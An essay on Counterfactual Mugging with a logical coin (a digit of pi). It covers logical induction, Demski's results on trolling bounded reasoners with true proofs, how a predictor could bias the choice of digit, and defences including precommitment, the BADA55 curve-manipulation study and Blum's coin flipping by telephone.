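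A poor track record doesn't always count against that price. *Logical Induction* describes a sequence built in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. Each block is tied to one remote digit of pi, and its sentences are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of one half. But after a large block turns out true, nearly all the sentences the reasoner has priced at 50 cents are true, and the next block may reverse this. The share of true sentences never settles, so the definition above doesn't cover the sequence. A stronger version of the theorem does cover it, because it is restricted to weightings spread thinly enough for one answer to become known before much weight falls on the next. Playing Counterfactual Mugging a thousand times on one digit is similar, because all thousand results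 come from a single coin and will agree.

### From a long sequence to a single bet

Applied to pi, the theorem depends on the unproven assumption that efficient methods can't find any bias in the digits at the chosen positions. Even if that assumption is true, the theorem guarantees only that, for any margin of error, the price of each new sentence eventually stays within that margin of one half. It doesn't specify when. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. Every price could be set to zero on day 23 and the market would still meet the criterion, so an agent offered the bet that day can't justify its probability just by being a logical inductor. *ARCHES* adds that the theory gives no usable estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

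This gap matters less at Nesov's original stakes, where any probability above 1/101 is enough to justify paying.

A single statement also has no frequency of its own. It belongs to many sequences, and the theorem applies only to those that an efficient program can list. If a predictor has already worked out many digits and picks one because of its value, an efficient program that doesn't know those values generally can't list such picks, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them.

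The theorem also does not cover sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Their prices settle strictly between $0 and $1, but nothing makes them approach 50 cents. The paper's lower limit on the eventual price is a constant multiplied by 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out the sentence. For a complicated sentence, this limit allows a price very close to zero.

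Savage's question was about the effort that thinking takes, and logical induction doesn't answer it. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm wastes resources and doesn't decide what to think about, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from choices instead of probabilities. Their agent faces a series of decision problems, which can include bets on digits of pi. Efficiently computable hypotheses recommend options, each with a promised reward. A rational agent, on their account, tests each hypothesis infinitely often and follows the ones whose promised rewards are borne out. Such agents learn to value a pseudorandom lottery at its expected reward. For example, they would come to value a lottery at $4,950 if it paid $10,000 on odd digits and cost $100 on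 even ones, and the digits were pseudorandom. This is closer to what a bettor needs than a list of prices, but it again depends on an endless series of bets, and Nesov's predictor makes its offer only once.

### Leading a reasoner astray with true proofs

A predictor may be able to move a reasoner's probability away from one half without lying. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers reasoners whose probabilities a program can compute and who use Bayes's rule to update on each new theorem. It assumes that they respect elementary logic and give no theorem a probability of zero. Someone who chooses which theorems to prove to such a reasoner, and in what order, can push its probability for an unsettled statement as high or as low as they like.

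In the simplest version of the proof, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, an adversary attacks a statement x. The adversary looks for a theorem t that the reasoner hasn't yet recognised and to which the reasoner gives a probability of at most one half given x. Such a theorem must exist. Otherwise the reasoner would give every theorem a probability above one half given x and every refutable sentence a probability below one half, and a program could use those probabilities to tell theorems from refutable sentences. Logicians have proved that no program can do this.

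The adversary then proves "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. This removes the cases where x is true and t is false, which made up at least half of the probability of x, but none of the cases where x is false. The odds on x (its probability divided by the probability that it is false) therefore fall by at least half. The adversary can then look for another theorem and do the same again. A similar method with refutable sentences pushes the odds up. Demski compares the first step to learning of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a strange consequence of the axiom of choice that may make a person doubt the axiom.

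In the bet, let x be the statement that the digit has the parity that brings the reward. An agent that starts at one half has odds of 1 to 1, and after k halvings of the odds its probability is 1/(1 + 2^k). After six halvings the probability is 1/65, and the paying policy still has a positive expected gain. After a seventh it is 1/129, and paying has an expected loss of about $22. So seven true but irrelevant proofs are enough to make an agent refuse a bet that it valued at $4,950, and with equal stakes one proof would be enough. This problem can affect digits too, since Demski points out that his method can make a reasoner badly wrong about statements that somebody later proves or refutes.

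The natural defence is for the reasoner to ask why it is being shown these particular proofs. In a discussion Demski reports, somebody compared this to judging the colours in a ball pit from a few balls that someone holds up, where the right conclusion depends on whether that person picked them at random. But his follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, sketches a result suggesting that the manipulation is fairly easy, even for an adversary too weak to find proofs that halve the odds. He worried less about outside adversaries than about reasoners that mislead themselves by the order in which they happen to look for proofs. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he came to doubt some of his earlier assumptions about how a limited reasoner should update, partly because of this result.

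Sam Eisenstat found a reasoner that resists the attack, and Demski describes it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The reasoner starts with a fixed chance for every sentence and imagines drawing sentences one at a time according to those chances, rejecting any draw that elementary logic shows to contradict the earlier ones. It treats the resulting list as the order in which it will learn true sentences. When somebody proves a theorem, the reasoner updates both on the theorem being true and on it coming next. Until the reasoner has settled x, x always has at least its starting chance of being drawn next, so the probability of x can never fall below that chance. Likewise, it can never rise above 1 minus the starting chance of "not x". Eisenstat also showed that the probabilities eventually converge, and that their final values depend only on which sentences the reasoner learns and not on the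 order.

This protection is weak for any particular coin. The starting chances of all sentences add up to 1, so at most 101 sentences can have a starting chance of 1/101 or more. For every other sentence, the guaranteed minimum is below the threshold in Nesov's bet, and an adversary might still push the agent's probability low enough to make paying look like a mistake.

*An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* describes logical induction as untrollable too, although it isn't exactly a Bayesian method. If an adversary could keep driving a market price down to 40 cents and back up to 60, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying at 40 and selling at 60. The price must therefore settle eventually. But the logical induction criterion allows any finite number of swings before then, and an adversary needs only one swing to change a single decision.

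## Whether the choice of statement must be random

Before the predictor can offer the bet, it must choose a decimal position in pi and decide whether odd or even means "pay". The 10,000th decimal is 8 and the 10,001st is 5. In Nesov's version even means "pay", so a predictor that wanted the $100 would do well to choose the 10,000th. In 2013, a commenter under *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* asked whether the predictor had made either choice at random and, if it hadn't, how anyone could be sure that the coin was fair.

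The reply was that the post measures fairness by the agent's initial logical uncertainty. If the agent gives odd and even the same probability before calculating, the coin is fair for that agent. This measure leaves out uncertainty about which of many possible predictors the agent will meet. The person replying admitted this was a big assumption, because nobody understood logical uncertainty very well. Another comment added that the predictor in the post plays unconditionally, meaning its program has no branch that makes it play only in certain circumstances.

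The questioner wasn't prepared to trust the predictor that far, because all anyone knows about it is that it doesn't lie, and it might be honest without being fair. If it also said that it had chosen the statement fairly, the questioner would accept the digit as equivalent to an ordinary coin. The predictor could choose fairly by rolling a die to pick from a set of statements, half of them true, or by deciding to make the bet before calculating the digit, while it still gave each answer a probability of one half.

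The predictor's honesty protects the agent better in the original bet than in the version with a digit. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, the predictor says that it tossed a fair coin and would have paid a willing agent on heads. If it is honest, the coin was fair and the predictor doesn't stay away whenever heads comes up. With a digit, the promise to pay is ambiguous. Suppose the predictor searched for an even digit, found the 8, and now says it would have paid if that digit had been odd. If this means that it would have paid after running the same search, the promise is false, because the search would have moved on to another position and the predictor would still have asked for $100. But it could mean that the predictor would have kept to the same position and paid. It can promise that sincerely, because its search guarantees that it never has to pay.

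Requiring the program to always play doesn't solve this either. A program could find the first even digit after position 10^15, announce it and ask for $100. It would always play, and an agent with a policy of paying would lose $100 every time. The reply works only if the program also contains a fixed position and a fixed meaning for odd and even, and then the questioner can ask why its author chose those.

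### Statement, meaning and offer

The predictor's selection rule is its procedure for picking the statement, deciding which truth value means "pay", and deciding whether to offer the bet. A bias in any of these choices can make the coin unfair.

A predictor that can calculate digits before choosing the statement needs about two attempts on average to find one with the outcome it wants, and the digit position it announces need not look suspicious.

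Fixing the position in advance doesn't help if the predictor can still choose whether even or odd means "pay". Suppose a referee picks the 10,000th decimal. The predictor looks it up, sees that it is 8, and announces that even means "pay". If the referee had picked the 10,001st, which is 5, the predictor would have announced that odd means "pay". An agent that kept records over many such bets would find that about half of the digits were even and that even meant "pay" about half the time, but that it had paid in every bet.

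A little algebra explains how two even-handed records can hide a completely rigged bet. Let t be the agent's probability that the digit is even, and m its probability that even means "pay". Suppose the two are independent, so that learning one would not change the agent's probability for the other. The probability of the paying result is then

tm + (1 − t)(1 − m).

If either t or m is one half, this equals one half whatever the other is. So one even choice is enough, provided the two are independent. They are not in the last example, because the predictor matches the meaning to the digit. Both t and m are one half there, yet the paying result is certain.

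Finally, the predictor could let other people fix both the position and the meaning of the digit, calculate the digit, and approach the agent only if the result means asking for money. The stipulation of unconditional play rules out this trick. A predictor limited to this trick makes less money, because about half the time the digit has the other meaning and it can't approach the agent. But if it can come back later with a new digit, it has in effect regained the power to choose the statement.

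### How much bias the stakes can absorb

An agent doesn't need to be sure that the predictor is fair. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that the predictor always arranges the paying result, and that otherwise the coin is fair. A policy of paying costs $100 against the first kind of predictor and gains $4,950 on average against the second, so its expected value is

4,950(1 − q) − 100q.

This is positive as long as q is below 99/101, or about 0.98. So at Nesov's stakes, an agent that is 90% sure it is dealing with a cheat should still adopt the policy of paying, which it values at $405. The 2013 questioner was right that honesty doesn't guarantee fairness, but in the original bet the agent would have to be more than about 98% sure of a cheat before refusing became the better policy.

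For a prize R and a request C, the limit on q is (R − C)/(R + C), so smaller prizes lower it. With a prize of $120 it is 20/220, or 1/11, so a suspicion of 10% is enough to make paying a mistake. With equal stakes the limit is zero, and any suspicion makes paying a mistake. If a cheat's only available trick is to stay away after an unfavourable digit, a policy of paying loses an average of $50 to the cheat instead of $100, because half the time the cheat never appears. The limit then rises to 0.99 at Nesov's stakes and to 1/6 with the $120 prize.

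The method in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* can accommodate this calculation, although the reply in the thread set the predictor's motives aside. Its agent assigns weights to mathematical theories, including some that may be inconsistent. One theory might be Peano arithmetic plus the statement that the billionth digit of pi is even, and another might add that it is odd. The post also proposes assigning weights to different universes, each described by a program. An agent could put weight 1 − q on a universe whose predictor has the digit's position and the meaning of odd and even built in, and weight q on a universe whose predictor searches for a digit that suits it. With equal weights on odd and even, the first universe, which is fair, contributes 4,950(1 − q). The second contributes −100q, because the search ends in a request for money under either theory. Assuming that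 fairness depends only on logical uncertainty amounts to setting q to zero.

The q in the formula is the agent's suspicion *before* the predictor asks for money. A cheat always asks and a fair predictor asks only half the time, so the request is evidence of cheating and raises the suspicion to 2q/(1 + q). An updateless agent shouldn't put this higher figure into the formula. The formula already includes the chance that a fair predictor asks because the digit is unlucky, so using the higher figure would count the request twice. With the $120 prize and q at 0.08, paying is worth $1.20. The request raises the suspicion to about 0.15, and an agent that used that number would calculate a loss of about $6.30 and refuse.

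### The 2012 exchange about motives

A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* had already argued in 2012 that one can't analyse the bet without knowing how the predictor works. The predictor's motives can't affect the result of a quantum coin toss. If the bet instead depends on a digit, the predictor may have picked that digit because of its value.

Someone answered with a case that seems to leave no room for motives, in which the agent cares about a single world and that world's program hard-wires the predictor to use the millionth digit of pi. The sceptic replied that one would then need to know where the program came from. If a second predictor wrote it, the same doubt applies to that predictor. If the program is just the laws of physics, the digit is as good as an ordinary coin toss, but Counterfactual Mugging is a poor model of typical physical laws, and nobody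 would ever face a bargain under those laws that depends on 2 + 2 being 5. The person who proposed the case responded that an agent might still have to accept bargains about harder facts that its future versions will find trivial.

The sceptic concluded that whether the agent should pay depends on the predictor's original motivation. If the predictor chose the statement fairly, the choice was equivalent to a quantum coin toss at some point in the chain of causes, and the agent should pay and keep paying, however obvious the answer later becomes. If the choice wasn't fair, there is no general advice to give.

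I think the sceptic's opponent had the better of the next step.

That person objected that quantum physics has nothing to do with decision theory, and asked what the sceptic would say in a deterministic universe where nobody had heard of quantum physics. Agents there with limited computing power would still encounter things that looked very much like random noise. The sceptic partly conceded, describing a quantum toss as a simple way to provably cut causal links and accepting that cryptographic schemes might offer an equivalent guarantee.

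One comment proposed a compromise in which the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to check the digit for oddness or evenness. This removes the predictor's influence, because m in the formula above is then one half and the paying result has a probability of one half whatever the digit is. The comment suggested that the problem otherwise keeps the same properties, but the bet now uses a physical coin, and there is now a consistent story in which the agent gets the reward.

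### A choice made for irrelevant reasons

The thread also describes a predictor that uses no randomness. It rewards the agent if the 10^10th digit of pi is 0, 2 or 5. It chose those digits because people have ten fingers (presumably since 2, 5 and 10 divide ten, with 10 written as 0). To decide whether to reward or punish the agent, it went through the letters of "reward" and "punish" until it found one that was second, fifth or tenth in the alphabet. It found E, the fifth letter, in "reward", so it chose to reward the agent.

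The reply was that if these were the only reasons, and the agent could verify that, it should behave as if the event were random with a probability of 0.3, even if the predictor had used the tenth digit of pi instead of the 10^10th. At Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying is worth $2,930 if the reward result has a probability of 0.3. With the $120 prize, the same policy loses $34, even though the predictor's reasons for choosing the statement are just as innocent.

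The 0.3 in the claim about the tenth digit can measure ignorance of the predictor's choice, but not of pi, since many people know that the tenth decimal is 5. There are 120 ways to pick three different digits out of ten, and any given digit belongs to 36 of them, which is 0.3 of the total. So someone who knows pi perfectly but has no idea which three digits the predictor will name should expect the reward with probability 0.3. This would be true even if pi turned out to have very few 5s.

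Once that person hears the numbers 0, 2 and 5, they know the result. The advice to keep acting as if the probability were 0.3 is therefore meant for an updateless agent. Even an updateless agent would have no earlier ignorance to return to if it had already guessed the part about the fingers.

The person who gave the reply concluded that an agent can keep paying when it can verify an honest attempt at randomness, because nobody can then use the bet to pump money out of the agent.

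An agent that can't verify the choice can still limit its losses if the same predictor keeps returning with new digits. Suppose the agent initially assigns a 1% probability to the predictor being a cheat. Each request for payment doubles the odds that the predictor is cheating, because a fair predictor would ask for payment only half the time. After ten requests in a row, the probability is about 91%, and paying is still worth about $345 on the next bet. After thirteen, it is about 98.8%, which is over the limit, so the agent should refuse the fourteenth request. A cheat can therefore take at most $1,300 from it. An updateless agent can adopt this plan without inconsistency, because it knew the results of earlier bets before the current offer.

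### Averaging over predictors

Another defence of one half does not require asking about the particular predictor. It came up in the discussion of Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, the problem that prompted the 2012 post. In that problem, the agent wants only paperclips. A predictor announces that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that it has therefore put the agent in control of a universe it made, which can yield either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have made a universe that could yield either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples, and put a staple maximizer in control.

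The staple maximizer now asks the agent to hand over the universe. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, both would have wanted a deal to give each other control. The agent expects 0.5 × 10^20 paperclips with the deal and 0.5 × 10^10 without it. Handing over the universe corresponds to paying the $100.

Nesov said in the discussion that he would keep the money in Counterfactual Mugging with a logical coin, provided all the agents trying to coordinate can access the coin's value. His opponent doubted this, arguing that about half of all logical coins fall heads, so an agent does better by always paying, given a reasonable view of which predictors exist. The opponent admitted that bringing in other predictors was "cheating".

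Nesov agreed that it was. An agent that reasons like this is coordinating with the players of other bets as well as with its own counterpart on the other result, and the thought experiment doesn't mention any other bets. His opponent suggested asking which decision theory would do well on problems of this type. Nesov answered that a theory that takes the whole pie does well, because it gets each particular pie whole, and that dividing all possible pies at once is a different problem. He thought cooperation was right only to the extent that one can't isolate the thought experiment from its other possible instances, and in that case the problem statement should make its scope explicit. The opponent accepted this.

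Suppose a thousand agents each face a different digit, and the digits split evenly between the two outcomes. If all the agents have a policy of paying, 500 collect $10,000 and 500 lose $100, so the group gains $4.95 million. That is a strong reason to pay if the agents share their money or each cares about the total. An agent that cares only about its own money and already knows its digit gains nothing from the other 999 bets. Nesov's objection is a good one, because the average supports paying only with an extra assumption about what the agent values or what its choice controls.

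A comment under the 2012 post supports his case, perhaps unintentionally. The commenter would hand over the universe because there are presumably a vast number of parallel universes with similar games, and the roles are reversed in almost exactly half of them. The commenter noted that the same reasoning would apply without any calculation of pi, if the predictor just flew to a planet, found two agents with unrelated goals, and offered one of them the choice. If averaging over universes works equally well without a logical coin, it can't explain why a logical coin is fair.

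The average also depends on whether predictors choose digits fairly, which the 2013 questioner doubted. Half of all digits may be even, but it doesn't follow that half of the digits chosen by predictors are. If every predictor searched for a digit that suited it, an agent could meet a thousand of them and pay every time. Anyone who wants to average over predictors must first say how many of them cheat, which amounts to specifying q.

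However, an agent can use q without accepting the rest of the averaging argument. It faces one predictor and doesn't know how that predictor chose the digit, so it can weigh the possibilities without caring about players of other bets. An exchange in *All of winwonce's Comments + Replies*, a page of discussion involving one LessWrong user, draws a related distinction between two rival predictors, Omega and Nomega. Even if the two were equally likely beforehand, an updateless agent that has met Omega has far more influence over Omega's behaviour than over Nomega's, including in the world where Omega's coin fell the other way. By the same reasoning, the agent only has to average over predictors it can't tell apart. If it could recognise a cheat on sight, it could have a separate policy of refusing cheats.

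### Independence as far as the agent can tell

The cases so far suggest that the choice must be independent of the truth value, as far as the agent can tell, and that randomness is one way to secure this. Yuan, for example, gives each possible value of the googolth digit of pi a probability of about 1/10, while stressing that it is a particular digit, "not a randomly selected one". The position, 10^100, is a conspicuously round number, and nobody can calculate the digit there, so he can't have chosen the position for the digit's value. A predictor has to learn the digit eventually, but it gives the agent the same assurance if it chooses the position and decides what the digit will mean before calculating it.

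The words "as far as the agent can tell" are needed because a coin can be fair to an agent even when the predictor is certainly cheating. *Probability is in the Mind* describes a coin that you know is biased, though you don't know in which direction. On its Bayesian view, you should still give heads a probability of one half. Likewise, if the agent knows that the predictor has rigged the bet but thinks it equally likely to be rigged for or against the agent, the paying result has a probability of one half. The digit and its meaning are independent given what the agent knows, even though the predictor deliberately matched them.

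Those equal chances would be harder to justify for a predictor than for a coin. The paying result can earn the predictor $100 and the reward result can cost it $10,000, so an agent that knows nothing else about the predictor has some reason to think it is more likely to be greedy than generous. However, it is unclear whether a being like Omega has any use for $100.

The agent has to be ignorant of the statement's truth value or of the choice, as well as having no reason to think that one depends on the other. The 2012 thread includes a predictor that runs whichever logical Counterfactual Mugging has the shortest description in Python, regardless of who wins. But the shortest program might well use something as simple as whether 0 is even, and an agent could work out both the program and its result beforehand. In the formula, t and m would then each be 0 or 1, and the result would be certain.

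A random choice doesn't guarantee a fair coin either. The 2013 questioner's die works only because it picks from a set in which half of the statements are true. Suppose the predictor draws up a list of six statements, five of which lead to the paying result, and then rolls a fair die in front of the agent. The reward result then has a probability of 1/6. Paying still gains about $1,583 on average at Nesov's stakes, but it loses about $63 with the $120 prize. The agent would learn nothing about the list from watching the die.

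## Ways of choosing the statement that the predictor cannot steer

A predictor that already knows a digit can exploit any part of the choice it still controls: the digit's position, the meaning of odd and even, or the decision to make the offer. At least five procedures take away some of that control. In Nesov's story, the agent hears of the bet only when the predictor asks for money, so it can't observe any of these procedures. It has to rely on the predictor's description, which can leave out a lot even if the predictor is honest.

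### Tossing a coin for the meaning

A comment in the 2012 thread proposed that the predictor name a position in pi and then toss a physical coin. If the coin lands heads, an odd digit means "pay"; if it lands tails, an even digit does. The probability of "pay" is then one half whatever the digit is, so knowing pi doesn't change an agent's odds. The digit is unnecessary, since the predictor could replace it with 0 without changing the bet.

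The digit helps only if the coin is biased. Let the probability that the digit is even be ½ + a, and the probability that even means "pay" be ½ + b. If the two are independent, the paying result has probability ½ + 2ab. If the agent gives "even" a probability of 0.51 and the coin makes even mean "pay" 60% of the time, this is 0.502, which is much closer to fair than the coin alone. But a predictor that has already calculated the digit could choose a coin biased toward the result it wants. The digit and the coin would then no longer be independent, and the agent's ignorance of the digit would not protect it.

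The agent also has to trust that the predictor tossed the coin only once. A predictor that tosses up to three times, stopping when it gets the result in which it asks the agent to pay, has a 7/8 chance of getting that result. It can still truthfully say that a fair coin decided the meaning. An honest predictor should therefore add that it would have kept to the first toss and made the offer either way.

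### Drawing the position at random

The predictor could instead announce that an even digit means "pay" and draw the digit's position at random from a stated range. Six rolls of a ten-sided die, for example, pick one of the first million decimals. The chance of the paying result is then the share of even digits in the range. Of the first million decimals, 499,748 are even, so the reward result has a probability of 0.500252 and paying is worth $4,952.55. That figure holds even for someone who knows all million digits, because they don't know how the die will land.

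A random draw doesn't help if the predictor chose the range to suit itself. Decimals 69 to 78 of pi are 6, 4, 0, 6, 2, 8, 6, 2, 0 and 8, which are all even. If the agent is asked to pay when the digit is even, even a perfectly random draw from those ten positions will always cost a paying agent $100.

A wide range makes this trick much less effective. Suppose the digits behave like fair tosses, and the predictor divides the first trillion decimals into a million blocks of a million digits and looks for the block with the most even digits. That block would typically have about 502,400 even digits. The reward result would have a probability of about 0.4976, so paying would be worth about $4,926 at Nesov's stakes. With a prize of $120, it would be worth $9.47 instead of $10.

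The agent should check that the range of positions is wide. It must also trust that the predictor drew only once, since a predictor that can redraw until it gets a digit it likes is in effect choosing the position. If the range lies beyond the digits people have computed, the agent also assumes that about half of the digits there are even.

### Settling the terms before calculating

A predictor can't tailor the bet to a digit it doesn't know. Before it starts calculating, it could write down the digit's position, what odd and even will mean, the stakes, and a promise to make the offer whatever happens. This method needs no random device. The person who raised the question in 2013 was willing to accept it, provided that the predictor gave each answer a probability of one half when it decided.

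The proviso requires the predictor to be ignorant, and the agent's own ignorance isn't enough. Suppose the predictor can guess the parity of distant digits correctly 60% of the time, and makes the parity it guesses the one on which it asks for payment. The reward outcome then has probability 0.4. A policy of paying still has an expected value of $3,940 at Nesov's stakes, but with the $120 prize it loses $12 on average.

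It is hard to check what the predictor knew. A dated and witnessed document proves when the terms were settled, but not that the predictor hadn't already calculated the digit. The digit's position gives some evidence, since a company with a known stock of computers probably hasn't computed the 10^15th decimal, which lies well beyond the published record. The same choice by Omega would prove very little, because nobody knows the limits of Omega's computing power. A much more distant digit might be one that even Omega hadn't computed, but then it would be doubtful that Omega could ever settle the bet.

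A predictor can also mislead the agent with genuine documents, written before it calculated any of the digits. It could deposit twenty, each naming a different position, then calculate all twenty digits and visit the agent with a document whose digit came out even. To rule this out, the agent needs to know that the predictor deposited only one document, or that it will carry out all the bets it deposited.

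### Following a public rule

Choosing the statement by a public rule is meant to leave the predictor no choice over it. For example, a rule from the thread under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* picks the bet with the shortest description in Python.

This rule would be hard to check. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will eventually do. The more serious problem is that somebody chose the rule, and another programming language or measure of length might produce a bet with the opposite result.

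Cryptographers have studied how much freedom such a choice gives. In elliptic-curve cryptography, people protect messages with calculations on a mathematical curve, usually one published by a standards body. Two numbers, a and b, determine the curve once the body has chosen the number system. A dishonest body that secretly knew how to break a small fraction of curves would want one of those to become the standard. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues wrote a mock manual for such a body, *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015). They had no secret weakness to exploit, so they picked the string BADA55 and treated a curve as weak if its numbers contained that string.

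Bernstein and colleagues began with curves whose numbers come from hashing a published seed. Whoever publishes the seed can try many seeds first, although a 2010 standard quoted on SafeCurves, a website about the security of such curves, claims that this method ensures the numbers "cannot be predetermined". Using a cluster of 41 graphics processors, the group needed less than seven hours to find a curve whose b begins with BADA55EC, which random seeds would produce about once in four billion tries.

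A German consortium called Brainpool had already objected to unexplained seeds and used well-known constants instead. Cryptographers call these "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", because a familiar constant such as pi seems to leave no room for a trick. Bernstein and colleagues allowed themselves only 17 constants, including pi, e, √2 and cos(1), along with their reciprocals. That made about 34 starting points. They then varied details that few readers would question:

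- 10 hash functions
- 9 ways of adding a counter to the constant
- 6 input lengths and 2 orders for storing the bytes
- 8 ways of deriving the inputs for a and b from each other
- about 3 ways of extracting bits from the constant

Multiplying these gives roughly 880,000 procedures, or about 2^20. BADA55 should appear in the parameter a of about one in 130,000 curves, so several of the procedures should produce it. The paper presents one based on cos(1), with the excuse that earlier standards had already used e, pi and sin(1). It also gives a second, based on e, to reassure readers that the researchers had picked the string in advance. They estimate that also varying the choices they had left aside, such as the prime, would raise the count above 2^30, or about a billion. In their experience, people who see a single procedure notice only a few of the ways it could have differed and can't believe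 there were a million alternatives.

Rules that ask for the smallest or first suitable number are closer to the shortest-program rule and leave less freedom, but still a lot. Bernstein and colleagues could justify hundreds of thousands of different curves under a procedure that Microsoft researchers had proposed, by varying what counts as "first" and "suitable".

A predictor that wants an even digit has a far easier job than someone looking for a one-in-130,000 string. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016), a later paper that draws on the BADA55 work, considers a chooser with N independent candidates, each of which has the wanted property with probability ε. The chance that at least one has it is

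1 − (1 − ε)^N.

For the parity of a digit, ε is one half, so with N equally natural rules the reward result has a probability of only 1/2^N. At Nesov's stakes, paying is still worth about $58 with six rules, where the probability is 1/64, but loses about $21 with seven, where it is 1/128. With the $120 prize, two rules are enough to make paying a mistake. For example, the hundredth decimal of pi is odd (9) and that of e is even (4), and a predictor could defend either constant as the obvious choice.

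These figures assume that the predictor compared several rules and picked one that suited it. An agent has less reason to worry if it finds only one rule natural, or knows that other people fixed the rule before anyone had thought of the bet. It should still run the rule if it can, to check that the rule produces the statement. Bernstein and colleagues found that Brainpool's published procedure did not generate any of its standard curves below 512 bits, and they found no sign that anyone had pointed this out. A procedure that does generate them appeared only in a later document.

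### Choosing the position together

The agent could also help to choose the position. If the agent and the predictor took turns naming numbers and added them up, whoever went last would control the total. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. One party sends a message that fixes its choice without revealing it, and opens the message after the other has chosen.

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) describes a way for two people who don't trust each other to toss a coin remotely. In Blum's example, Alice and Bob are divorced, live in different cities, and want to toss for the car. If Bob called heads and Alice told him he had lost, he couldn't check. Instead, Alice commits to a number, Bob guesses a property of it, and Alice reveals the number. The result depends on whether Bob guessed right.

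In the bet, the agent can take Alice's role and the predictor Bob's. Suppose they agree to use one of decimals 33 to 40 of pi, which are 2, 8, 8, 4, 1, 9, 7 and 1. Half of these digits are even, and an even digit means "pay". Three coin flips give three binary digits, enough to pick one of the eight positions.

The predictor multiplies two primes, 7 and 11, and sends the agent the product, 77. The agent picks 9 at random, squares it to get 81, and sends back 4, the remainder after dividing by 77. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 2, 9, 68 and 75. The Jacobi symbol, which anyone can compute without knowing the primes, is +1 for 9 and 68 and −1 for 2 and 75. The predictor guesses that the symbol of the agent's number is +1. The agent reveals the 9, the predictor checks that its square leaves 4, and they record a 1 because the guess was right. They would have recorded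 a 0 if it had been wrong.

They play the other two flips in the same way. (Blum has Alice send all her remainders at once, so that the guesses can't depend on earlier results.)

| Agent's number | Remainder it sends | Jacobi symbol | Predictor's guess | Binary digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 72 | 25 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 74 | 9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The binary number 101 is 5, so they count five places from position 33 to the 38th decimal. That digit is 9, which is odd, so the predictor owes $10,000 to an agent that would have paid.

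If the agent had disliked the first guess, it might have wanted to claim that its number was 2. But 9 − 2 = 7, which is one of the secret primes. In general, anyone who knows two such numbers with opposite Jacobi symbols can factor the product, so an agent that can't factor it can't switch. The number 77 is easy to factor, but Blum used 80-digit primes and thought that a thousand of the fastest computers of 1980 could not factor their product within five years. People have since factored products of that length, so a modern run would need larger primes.

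The agent should make the commitment, and a predictor as powerful as Omega should guess. The predictor learns nothing about the symbol from the remainder, however fast it computes, because two of the four possible numbers have each symbol. The commitment, however, binds only a party that can't factor the product. If the predictor committed instead, it could factor the product and reveal a number with whichever symbol it preferred.

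The agent still has to check the product, because with some badly chosen products, all the possible numbers have the same symbol. Blum includes a test with 80 random challenges, which a bad product passes with probability 1/2^80.

Omega can also predict the agent, an advantage that Blum had no reason to consider. If Omega can work out which number the agent will think of, it can guess right or wrong as it pleases without learning anything from the remainder. Blum assumes that both parties have true random number generators, and here the agent needs one that Omega can't predict. With one, the agent can make the position random even if Omega guesses dishonestly.

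Either party might also refuse to finish. Alice learns the result first, and could claim that Bob's guess never arrived. Blum has both sign their messages, so that a judge can force them to complete the exchange. In this bet, the predictor could wait for the position, calculate the digit and then decide not to make the offer, so it should also sign a promise to play. The agent has less reason to stop early if the digit is hard to calculate, because it won't yet know who has won when it learns the position.

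The procedure needs a version of the problem that the parties arrange in advance, unlike Nesov's original story, where the agent learns of the bet only afterwards. The 2012 problem has a suitable earlier stage, in which an AI that can't yet calculate the digit writes a program to play for it. Before writing the program, the AI could choose the digit's position jointly with the predictor, then give the program the signed messages as evidence. But an agent that knows about the bet that early might also be able to sign a contract to pay, which Nesov expressly ruled out. To keep his question open, the arrangement must let the agent contribute a number but not bind itself to pay.

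### Whether the coin is still logical

If a coin toss decides what the digit of pi means, the same digit would have brought the reward had the coin landed the other way. This removes the troubling feature of a logical coin, because the agent can give weight to that outcome without imagining a different pi.

The same is true of a random position when the range contains both kinds of digit. If the draw picks the 36th decimal, which is 4, the agent pays, but the draw could have picked the 38th, which is 9. In his September post, Nesov suggested, as an analogy, treating the position as a random variable, so that a different position corresponds to the coin landing the other way. But the position in his own bet is fixed at 10,000, so there is no real draw that could have gone differently.

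The predictor could also draw from k distant positions, an intermediate case between a fixed position and a draw from a million. If nobody has computed the digits at those positions and the agent treats them as independent fair tosses, the chance that all k have the same parity is 1/2^(k−1). When they all match, no draw could have produced the other result. The chance of this is 1 for k = 1, where the coin is purely logical, 1/2 for k = 2, and 1/512 for k = 10. With ten positions, someone who accepts the argument for paying with a physical coin, but gives no weight to impossible worlds, would pay at Nesov's stakes if at least one digit were odd, since paying would then be worth at least $910. The agent has to weigh an impossible world only if all ten digits are even, which has a chance of 1/1024.

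Choosing the position together also gives a physical coin if the agent's numbers come from a random device, as Blum requires.

If the predictor instead settles the terms before calculating the digit, it is ignorant when it chooses, but it may have chosen by a rule that could only have led to this position and this meaning. In that case, only a different digit could have given the reward result, and there is no world where the digit is different. The sceptic in the 2012 thread held that a fair choice must be equivalent to a quantum coin toss somewhere in the chain of causes. This predictor is a counterexample, because it tosses nothing and can still be fair to an agent that doesn't know the digit.

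With a fixed public rule, the agent still has to decide whether to pay when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. An agent that pays still needs something like the prior in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which gives weight to theories that may be inconsistent.

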